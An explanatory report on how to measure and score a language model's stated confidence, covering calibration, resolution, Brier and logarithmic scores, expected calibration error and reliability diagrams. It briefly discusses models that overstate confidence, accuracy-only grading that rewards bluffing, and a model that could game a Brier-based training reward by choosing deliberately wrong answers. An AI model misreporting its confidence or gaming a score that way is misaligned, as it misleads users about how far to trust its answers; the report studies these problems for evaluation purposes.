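# Scoring a Language Model's Confidence by Its Usefulness to Users

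## What is a language model's confidence, and what can be scored about it?

A language model's confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely one of its answers is to be correct. A model asked for the capital of Australia and the probability that its answer is right might reply "Canberra, 98%". Anyone who checks the answer can then score that probability, much as meteorologists score a forecast of a 70% chance of rain against whether it rained.

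People want a number for a model's confidence because the text of an answer gives little hint of its reliability. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" Each gave a specific expansion of the acronym, and all three were wrong. With a meaningful probability beside each answer, a reader would have known how much checking to do.

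### Ways of getting a confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted a model for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct", on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0. The model writes its guess and then a number, which is its stated confidence. Much of the literature calls this verbalized confidence.

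A researcher can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model uses to generate text. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, so that a long answer does not score low just for being long. This score reflects how likely the answer's text is to follow the text before it, rather than how likely the answer is to be true. Kim and Kang tested the effect of this difference by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, although the answers' accuracy was unchanged. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and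 question set, the change reversed whether the token score or the stated number looked better calibrated. This helps explain why earlier comparisons of the two reached opposite conclusions.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Such disagreement suggests that the model is guessing. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, drew ten answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. This requires generating ten answers instead of one, and a model that repeats the same mistake ten times appears fully confident.

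*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) also lists confidence estimates from separate models trained to predict whether an answer is right, and from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds estimates from the hedging words in the answer itself, which it converts into probabilities.

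Ghosh and colleagues tested whether these measures all capture the same thing, using five Qwen2.5 models, all small by 2026 standards. Raw stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with either sample agreement or internal probes. Even two ways of stating confidence on the same questions, as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five verbal labels, correlated at only 0.126. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The researchers also offered the models a bet on each question, with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Someone who is 90% sure should take that bet, since it earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points on average. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated 90 or more.

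Stated confidences often bunch on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that 92% of them fell on five values. It proposes a hybrid method that also uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", the method averages over the digits it could have written in each position, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a much finer number, and the share on the five most common values drops to 1%.

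Larger models can do better unaided. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its ratings clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

From here on, this report focuses mainly on the stated number. Ordinary users can see it in the reply, as they can hedging words, but it is already a probability and needs no conversion before scoring. It can be requested from any model that accepts a question, whereas companies that sell access to commercial models often withhold the token probabilities. Because the number is text that the model produces, training can also directly improve or worsen it.

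### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, each answer 100 questions and state their confidence in each answer.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Questions | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| B | 30% | 50 | 15 |
| C | 70% | 100 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that an assistant answers correctly, regardless of its stated confidence. It is 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.70 for C.

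Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Meteorologists call it reliability. C is perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is 70% and 70% of its answers are correct. B is also perfectly calibrated, since 45 of its 50 answers at 90% confidence are correct, as are 15 of its 50 answers at 30%. A's stated confidence is 90% but only 70% of its answers are correct, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration can only be measured over a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and can't show that 70% was the correct confidence.

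Resolution is how far stated confidence separates the answers that are likely right from those that are likely wrong. B has resolution because the answers it marks 90% are three times as likely to be right as those it marks 30%. A and C have none because each gives all its answers the same number. Resolution does not require the numbers to be correct. If B swapped its two labels, marking 30% where it is usually right and 90% where it is usually wrong, its calibration would be very poor but its resolution would not change. A user who noticed the pattern could still sort the answers as well as before.

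Good calibration can therefore be easy to achieve. Xia and colleagues simulated an estimator that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, on questions where half of the answers are right. Its calibration error was zero, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The real models that Ghosh and colleagues studied showed a milder version of this. On 842 questions for which they had every signal, stated confidence (given as verbal labels, and apparently recalibrated before scoring) differed from the observed frequencies by 0.033 on average, against 0.068 for agreement among samples. But sample agreement had twice the resolution. The models got about 28% of these questions right, and their stated confidence mostly stayed near that figure.

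Accuracy and the quality of stated confidence can also differ. In ConfidenceBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, while a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly. Yet their Brier scores (the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better) were almost identical, at 0.103 and 0.105, because the volunteer evidently had a good idea of which answers were likely to be wrong. One volunteer is weak evidence about people in general, but the comparison shows that a 12-point gap in accuracy can nearly disappear when confidence is also scored. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for picking among the four options at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

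### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. On 100 questions where each guess has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses earns about 10 points and makes about 90 false statements, which do not lower its score.

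A more careful model can score lower on accuracy. If Assistant B declined the 50 questions on which its stated confidence is 30%, it would give its user 35 fewer wrong answers, and 90% of its remaining answers would be right, but its accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.45. Kalai and colleagues give a real case from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Even so, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading by accuracy, repeated across most benchmarks, trains models to guess.

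A model that can state its confidence has less need to choose between bluffing and not answering. It can give its best guess with 10% confidence, and a grader can treat a wrong answer at 10% differently from a wrong answer at 90%. How the grader should treat them depends on what the stated confidence is for.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before computer programs reported how confident they were. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification (the practice of checking forecasts against what happened), noticed that people meant quite different things when they called a forecast "good". *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three such meanings.

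Consistency is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement. A forecaster is inconsistent if they believe the chance of rain is 40% but announce 70% because the public complains more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. Quality is the match between forecasts and events, and includes accuracy, calibration and resolution. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

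A forecast can have one of these without another. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but useful to hardly anyone. The group also describes a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. This forecast would score very badly on standard measures, but a forecaster writing the public bulletin might still find it very useful. A forecast can also be consistent but poor in quality, because a forecaster may sincerely believe something false.

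Murphy showed by example that a forecast's level of consistency directly affects both its quality and its value. The relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and may even be negative when a single measure stands in for all the aspects of quality, so a forecasting service can improve its score and leave its users worse off. Murphy described omitting uncertainty from forecasts altogether as "an extreme form of inconsistency" (quoted by Brown in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. If the information behind an answer supports only a 60% chance that it is right, giving the answer without any indication of uncertainty leaves out part of the information the model has.

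A model's stated confidence is consistent, or honest, when it matches what the model's own information supports. It has quality when it scores well against the outcomes, and value when it helps someone decide whether to rely on the answer.

Quality, value and consistency each need their own kind of evidence. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City. They could measure quality in detail because it requires only the forecasts and the observations. They could not quantify value without studying the people who used the forecasts, and they could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements. They remarked that consistency is the only kind of goodness wholly under the forecaster's control, and that it is hard for anyone else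 to verify.

It is unclear what should count as a language model's judgement. The closest candidates are token probabilities, agreement among samples and internal probes. Ghosh and colleagues found that the confidence a model states correlates only weakly with the last two. This could mean that the models misreport information they have. It could equally mean that the process that writes the stated confidence makes little use of that information, or that sample agreement and probes are poor guides to it.

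Which assistant is most useful may depend on how many answers the user can check. Someone who accepts every answer unchecked gets 70 right answers from A or C and only 60 from B. Someone with time to check half of the answers may prefer B, because 35 of its 40 errors are in the half that it marks 30%. C's user correctly expects 30 errors but gets no help finding them, while A's user expects 10 errors and gets 30. These comparisons concern quality and value, and we can't tell from the table which assistant is honest. A may have had grounds for 70% and inflated the number, or it may have had no sign that its accuracy was below 90%. Although C is perfectly calibrated, it may have been able to tell its easy questions from its hard ones and still said 70% for all of them.

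## Why does a proper scoring rule reward truthful probabilities, and what makes up a Brier score?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a score. Suppose Assistant A had grounds for 70% confidence and stated 90%. Some scoring rules would reward this exaggeration, but a proper one would not, because no other stated probability has a better expected score than the true one. The rule is strictly proper if every other stated probability has a worse expected score.

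Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, defines this by comparing two expected scores. Let q be the true probability of an event, p the probability that the forecaster states, and s(p, q) the expected score of that statement, where lower is better. Stating p instead of q then costs the forecaster

d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q).

The rule is proper if this cost is never negative, and strictly proper if it is zero only when p = q.

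"True probability" is ambiguous when the answer is simply yes or no, as with whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Here q can mean the forecaster's own belief, as it does in Bickel's (2007) *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, or a frequency, such as the share of correct answers among many similar ones. Under the first meaning, propriety means that forecasters get the best expected score by saying what they believe. That belief can differ from the frequency. A strictly proper rule encourages forecasters to state their best judgement, but that judgement may still be wrong, as Machete (2011) points out in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*.

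Propriety also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. A risk-averse forecaster may hedge. Bickel cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely, and has a particular kind of risk aversion, does best to state about 64%. The distortion was much smaller in most of the cases Bickel examined.

### The best report under the Brier score

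The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. For one answer it is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the score is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q.

The derivative with respect to p is 2p − 2q, which is zero only at p = q. The second derivative is 2, so this point is a minimum, and the Brier score is strictly proper. The same expression can take another form:

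(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for stating a probability other than q. The second part remains even when the stated probability equals q. If each of A's answers has a 70% chance of being right, stating 90% raises A's expected score by 0.2² = 0.04, from 0.21 to 0.25.

It may seem simpler to skip the squaring and score the absolute error, |p − y|. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

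This expected error is a straight line in p, so its lowest point lies at one end. The best statement is 100% when q is above 0.5 and 0% when q is below 0.5. When q is 0.5, every statement has the same expected error, and Hoessly (2025) uses this case in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* to show that the rule is not strictly proper. An assistant with a 70% chance of being right has an expected error of 0.42 if it says 70% and 0.30 if it claims certainty. The rule also ranks A (0.34) ahead of C (0.42), although they have the same accuracy and A is the overconfident one.

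Rewarding a forecaster with the probability they gave to the actual outcome has the same fault, because that reward equals 1 minus the absolute error. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this reward improper and uses its logarithm instead.

### Bounded and unbounded penalties

The logarithmic score is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, so lower is again better. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

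The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score cannot exceed 1, so going from 99% to 100% on a wrong answer adds only 0.02. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, so one wrong answer at 100% gives a model an infinitely bad average, however well it does on everything else. This is a practical problem for language models, which often state very high confidence. An evaluator can cap the stated confidence, but the penalty for each such mistake then depends on the cap. It is 4.61 with a cap of 99% and 6.91 with a cap of 99.9%.

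The Brier and logarithmic scores also penalize small errors differently. Under the Brier score, an error of one percentage point adds 0.0001 to the average penalty at any probability. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a small error is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains, so it grows as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Stating 51% when the truth is 50% adds about 0.0002. Stating 99% when the truth is 98%, which halves the stated chance of being wrong, adds about 0.0039, or 20 times as much.

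Machete compares errors in opposite directions. If the true chance is 70%, stating 90% and stating 50% have the same expected Brier score, 0.25. Their expected logarithmic scores are 0.765 and 0.693, so the more cautious error scores better under the logarithmic rule. Machete proves that this holds in general for equal-sized errors in the probability of the likelier outcome. The two rules can therefore rank two wrong statements differently. Between 89% and 50%, 89% has the better expected Brier score because it is slightly closer to 70%, but 50% has the better expected logarithmic score.

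Stephen Jewson objected to the Brier score in 2004 on similar grounds. His example is an event with a 10% chance of happening and two forecasts of it, one of 0% and one of 25%. The expected Brier scores are

0%: (0 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.10

25%: (0.25 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.1125

The Brier score therefore ranks the 0% forecast higher. Jewson found this unacceptable because the 0% forecast rules out an event that happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast is inexact but correctly treats the event as unlikely. The logarithmic score ranks the 25% forecast higher, since its expected penalty is about 0.40 for 25% and infinite for 0%.

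Hoessly, who reworks the example, grants that people may intuitively prefer the 25% forecast. He defends the score on the grounds that it is strictly proper and ranks forecasts by their distance from the true probability, which is 10 percentage points for the 0% forecast and 15 for the 25% forecast.

Strict propriety guarantees that the truthful forecast of 10% beats both of the others, with a score of 0.09, but it does not determine how to order two untruthful forecasts, so it cannot settle the dispute. The defence therefore depends on the second property, which the literature calls effectiveness. Bickel recounts an earlier argument in which Friedman held that a good rule should have this property and Nau replied that it is hard to justify. Whether an error of 10 points is better than one of 15 depends on what people do with the forecast. Someone who takes precautions at 10% or 25% but not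 at 0% is better off with a forecast of 25% than with 0%.

The mirror image of Jewson's example matters for chatbots. If a model's answers are right 90% of the time, it gets a better Brier score by stating 100% confidence (0.10) than by stating 75% (0.1125), because 100% is closer to the true rate, even though it is falsely certain.

The choice of rule depends partly on the task. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks in which overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends the logarithmic score for telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones. Each proper rule also amounts to an average over users with different needs.

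Bickel favours the logarithmic score, partly because it depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. With three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. In an example from *Who has the best probabilities?*, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 50% gets a better Brier score than one who gave it 55%. This cannot happen when the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong".

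The choice between the logarithmic and Brier rules often makes little difference to overall rankings. Bickel studied five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave a probability to each of four possible answers to every question. The exam used the logarithmic rule, and Bickel rescored it with a quadratic rule equivalent to Brier's. The two rankings of the students' total scores had a correlation of 0.991, though the correlation fell as low as 0.906 on single questions. Assistants B, C and A also rank in that order under both rules, with logarithmic scores of 0.468, 0.611 and 0.765 and Brier scores of 0.15, 0.21 and 0.25.

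### What makes up a Brier score

B did best even though it has the lowest accuracy of the three. We can see why by splitting the Brier score into parts, as Allan Murphy showed how to do in 1973.

The first step is to group the answers by stated confidence. In one group, let p be the stated confidence and a the share of answers that are right. Each answer's error p − y is the sum of (p − a), which is the same for the whole group, and (a − y), which averages zero over the group. When the errors are squared and averaged, the cross term therefore vanishes:

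average of (p − y)² = (p − a)² + average of (a − y)² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a).

The last step holds because a share a of the answers have y = 1, and the rest have y = 0.

The second step is to average over all the groups, weighting each by its number of answers. Let m be the accuracy over all questions. The average of a is m, so the average of a(1 − a) is m minus the average of a². The average of (a − m)² is the average of a² minus m². Putting these together gives

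average of a(1 − a) = m(1 − m) − average of (a − m)².

The whole score is then

Brier score = average of (p − a)² − average of (a − m)² + m(1 − m).

The first term is the calibration error, the squared gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The second is resolution, which is subtracted because it improves the score. It is large when the groups differ widely in accuracy. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the overall accuracy and is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right.

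| Assistant | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A's calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. B's uncertainty term is slightly worse than the others' because its accuracy of 0.60 is closer to one half, but its resolution more than offsets this. B's two groups have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, each 0.3 away from the overall 0.6, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

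The parts also show how much better labels could improve a score. If A replaced every "90%" with "70%", its calibration error would vanish and it would score 0.21, the same as C. No relabelling could lower the score further, because A has no resolution. Swapping B's two labels would worsen its score to 0.36 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.51, and undoing the swap would return it to 0.15. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that, for proper scores in general, recalibration (replacing each stated number with another according to a fixed rule) can reduce the calibration error to zero but leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

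Murphy's three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence. In practice, researchers often put a range of values, say 80% to 90%, into one bin and use the average confidence. The score then also includes the variance of the stated confidences within each bin, minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. For example, if all 100 of B's answers go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the calibration error and the resolution are both zero. The uncertainty is 0.24, and the variance and covariance are both 0.09, which gives 0.24 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.15. The total is the same as before, but B's resolution is now counted in the within-bin terms.

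Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same three parts, even for forecasts with more than two outcomes. Uncertainty is the expected score from always stating the overall frequency. Resolution is the average added penalty, measured by d, for stating the overall frequency instead of each group's own. Calibration error is the average added penalty for stating the forecaster's probabilities instead of each group's frequency. Under the logarithmic score, calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.154 − 0 + 0.611 for A and 0 − 0.205 + 0.673 for B.

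Calibration and resolution are both desirable in themselves, so this gives a reason to use proper scores that does not depend on incentives. Bröcker also proved that extra information never lowers resolution. If one forecaster's statements contain enough information to reproduce the statistical pattern of another's, the first has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. If neither forecaster's statements contain enough information to do this, which forecaster has more resolution may depend on the scoring rule.

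### Why expected calibration error is not proper

Machine-learning researchers often judge confidence by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. ECE resembles the first term of the decomposition but uses the plain gap instead of its square. A has an ECE of 0.20, and B and C each have an ECE of 0.

C gets this perfect result by saying 70% every time. Suppose C could distinguish its easy questions from its hard ones, with a 90% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 50% chance on the other 50. It would still expect 45 + 25 = 70 right answers. If it truthfully stated 90% and 50% instead of 70%, its expected Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17, because its resolution would rise from 0 to 0.04. Over a very large number of questions, its ECE would be 0 either way, so ECE would not reward C for stating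 the more informative probabilities.

With a limited number of questions, the less informative answer can get a better ECE on average. Chance makes each group's observed accuracy differ from its true value, and the difference tends to be larger in small groups. On 100 questions, truthful statements of 90% and 50% would produce an average ECE of about 0.045, while saying 70% throughout would produce a lower (better) average of about 0.033. Since a truthful forecaster can expect a worse score than one who withholds information, ECE is not proper.

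Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that developers should use calibration measures only to find faults they can fix, and should compare systems by their average proper scores. A system with some calibration error may still be better. If B said 100% and 20% instead of 90% and 30%, its ECE would rise to 0.10, but its Brier score would be 0.16, still much better than C's 0.21.

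### When the forecaster determines the event

This theory assumes that the forecaster does not affect the outcome. A meteorologist who states a 70% chance of rain does not affect whether it rains, but a language model writes both the answer and the confidence, and the outcome being forecast is whether that answer is right.

The uncertainty term, m(1 − m), depends on the weather when a forecaster predicts rain, but on the model itself when a language model predicts whether its own answers are right. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error, no resolution and no uncertainty, so its Brier score is a perfect 0. A model that is right 10% of the time and always states 10% scores 0.09, which is better than all three assistants.

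These models state truthful confidences, so they do not exploit a failure of propriety. Propriety guarantees only that the truthful confidence has the best expected score for a fixed answer, and it does not cover the choice of answer. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states that probability, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q), where lower is better. The expected score is 0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 20% chance, and 0 for obvious nonsense. The logarithmic score gives the same order, with 0.67, 0.50 and 0. A model that chose its answers only to minimize either score would choose the nonsense, so deliberately wrong answers are a concern when such scores are used as training rewards.

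Medical statistics has a milder form of this problem. Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across groups of patients with different underlying risks. In his simulations, predictions of osteoporosis that were 10 points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking had a median of 0.168. The flawed predictions scored far better because osteoporosis was rarer, at 7% of the sample against 26% for smoking. His formulas show that overstating a probability by 10 points adds 0.01 to the score, while a rise in the true probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.07 to the score of a perfect forecast. For a language model with no resolution, that rise would mean its accuracy had doubled.

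Hoessly considers comparisons of Brier scores on the same data meaningful, at least with enough cases. Two medical models that assess the same patients predict the same events, but two language models that answer the same questions predict different events, because each predicts whether its own answers are correct. A shared set of questions therefore does less to make their scores comparable than a shared set of patients does for medical models.

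One remedy is to fix the events in advance. An evaluator can ask every model for the probability that the same statement is true, or for the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question, as in the Stanford exam. No model can then improve its score by picking a worse answer. But such a test measures how well a model judges answers supplied by someone else, while a chatbot's user needs to know how far to trust the answer the chatbot wrote.

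Another remedy is to divide the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtract the result from 1. This compares each model with a constant forecast at its own accuracy. B then scores 0.375, C scores 0 and A scores −0.19. On ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the human volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores of 0.103 and 0.105, but their adjusted scores differ widely. Their accuracies imply uncertainty terms of 0.143 and 0.208, so the adjusted scores are about 0.28 for Gemini and 0.50 for the volunteer. Relative to their own accuracy, the volunteer's confidence was much more informative. However, the adjusted score no longer rewards answering more questions correctly, and it is undefined (0 divided by 0) for the model that is always wrong.

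## How do you read a reliability diagram, and when does it mislead?

A reliability diagram plots the share of a model's answers that are correct against the confidence the model stated. It shows at which confidence levels the model is overconfident or underconfident, which a single score can't show.

### Drawing and reading the diagram

The diagram for Assistant B plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. Each point represents the answers B gave with the same stated confidence. Of 100 questions, B said 90% on 50 and got 45 right, which gives a point at (0.9, 0.9). It said 30% on the other 50 and got 15 right, which gives a point at (0.3, 0.3).

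| Assistant | Stated confidence | Share right | Answers | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 100 | 0.2 below the diagonal |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | on the diagonal |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 50 | on the diagonal |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 100 | on the diagonal |

A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident, because fewer of its answers were right than its confidence implied, and a point above the diagonal means it was underconfident. If A's confidence had been 50% and it had still got 70 answers right, its point would be at (0.5, 0.7), 0.2 above the diagonal.

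For events such as rain, a forecast of 0% is as confident as one of 100%, so an overconfident forecaster has points above the diagonal at the low end and below it at the high end. In one set of US forecasts, precipitation followed 5% of the 0% forecasts and 94% of the 100% forecasts, so the forecasters were slightly overconfident at both ends. Precipitation also followed 47% of the 30% forecasts, which were too low.

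The points on a reliability diagram don't show how many answers each one represents. If B had said 90% on only 10 questions and got 9 right, its diagram would look the same, but its user would have far fewer answers to rely on and much weaker evidence that "90%" means 90%. A reliability diagram therefore needs a histogram of how often the model used each level of confidence. B's histogram has two bars of 50 answers, and C's has one bar of 100.

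The farther the points lie from a horizontal line drawn at the model's overall accuracy, weighting each point by its number of answers, the greater the model's resolution. B's two points lie 0.3 above and 0.3 below its line, while C's only point lies on its line. A model with a wide histogram can still have no resolution. If it used every number from 10% to 90% and was right 60% of the time at each, all its points would lie on the horizontal line.

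### From the diagram to ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose that group b contains n_b of the n answers, with average stated confidence p_b and a share a_b of right answers. Then

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − p_b|.

The first factor is a group's share of the histogram, and the second is the vertical distance from that group's point to the diagonal. ECE is therefore the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group share, which is 0.20 for A.

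ECE uses absolute values, so a model that is underconfident by 20 points has the same ECE, 0.20, as one that is overconfident by 20 points. Comparing ECE with average confidence minus accuracy recovers some of the missing information about direction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.108, or 10.8 points. The two figures are nearly equal, so almost all of its calibration error was overconfidence.

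### The record of weather forecasters

People can produce points close to the diagonal. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described US programmes in which weather forecasters gave their own probabilities for precipitation and for maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can state them reliably. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1981), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the wider research and also judged weather forecasters to be quite well calibrated, whereas people in most other experiments were overconfident, especially on hard tasks.

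Regular feedback is a plausible reason for the difference. For years, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. But the review also found that training improves calibration only to a limited extent, and forecasters, unlike the volunteers in other experiments, predict the same kind of event every day and have good data about it. Their record is therefore strong evidence that experienced people can be well calibrated at a familiar task, but weaker evidence that feedback alone would make them so.

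Calibration can also vary within one forecasting service. The Weather Channel's rain probabilities for 42 US locations in 2004–06, about 169,000 forecasts, were fairly well calibrated less than three days ahead and less reliable at longer range. The company also avoided forecasts of 50%, which is easy to see in a histogram of the forecasts.

### How bins and chance distort the picture

When a model gives many different confidence values, the evaluator has to group nearby ones into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result completely.

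Suppose a model assigns 79% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and gets all of them right, then assigns 81% on another 50 and gets 30 right. With ten bins of equal width, a boundary at 80% separates the two groups. Each group has a gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.21. With nine bins, both groups fall in the bin from about 78% to 89%. Their average confidence and combined accuracy are both 80%, so ECE is 0.

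*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows a similar problem with real forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, for July to September 2016. The diagram for one forecasting method changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. With 10 bins, the curve had a sharp spike near 25% that came from a bin containing few forecasts.

The choice of bins can also change which model looks better calibrated. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 19 language models with that of Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each option it receives instead of writing text. With bins of equal width, Claude Sonnet 5 had a median ECE of 0.075 over 15 labelling tasks, and Jev had 0.157. With bins that held equal numbers of answers, Sonnet 5 fell slightly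 behind Jev. Claude Opus 5 stayed ahead of Jev with every kind of bin, so that comparison is more trustworthy.

Chance is the other source of distortion. A calibrated model that says 90% on 10 questions has only a 39% chance of getting exactly 9 right. It has a 7% chance of getting 7 or fewer right, which would make it look at least as overconfident as A. On 100 such questions, its chance of getting 70 or fewer right, as A did, is less than one in a million.

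These chance errors don't cancel in ECE, because bins that do better than expected add to the total just as bins that do worse do. ECE therefore tends to be too high in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model says 70% on every question, its average ECE is about 0.01 over 1,000 questions, 0.04 over 100 and 0.07 over 25. Spreading the answers over several bins raises ECE further. With 30 answers divided equally among six confidence levels from 45% to 95%, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.15.

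An evaluator can calculate how large this effect should be. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, keeps each model's confidences and simulates 200 sets of outcomes in which each answer's probability of being right equals its stated confidence. The average ECE across these sets is the "null ECE", which is the ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences. An observed ECE is little evidence of miscalibration unless it is clearly above the null ECE.

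### Consistency bars and the CORP method

The same kind of simulation can add consistency bars to the diagram. These bars, introduced in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007), show how far each point could plausibly fall from the diagonal if the forecasts were calibrated. The evaluator simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities many times, records the share of right answers in each bin, and draws a bar over the range that holds, say, 90% of those shares.

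For B's 50 answers at 90%, the bar runs from 41 to 48 right answers, or from 0.82 to 0.96. For its 50 answers at 30%, the bar runs from 10 to 20, or from 0.20 to 0.40. A's bar runs from 85 to 95 right answers out of 100, so its 70 right answers fall far outside it. B's point at 30% is exactly on the diagonal, but the bar there is so wide that a model that is right 35% of the time when it says 30% could easily produce the same point. In a diagram with ten bins and 90% bars, about one point will fall outside its bar even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

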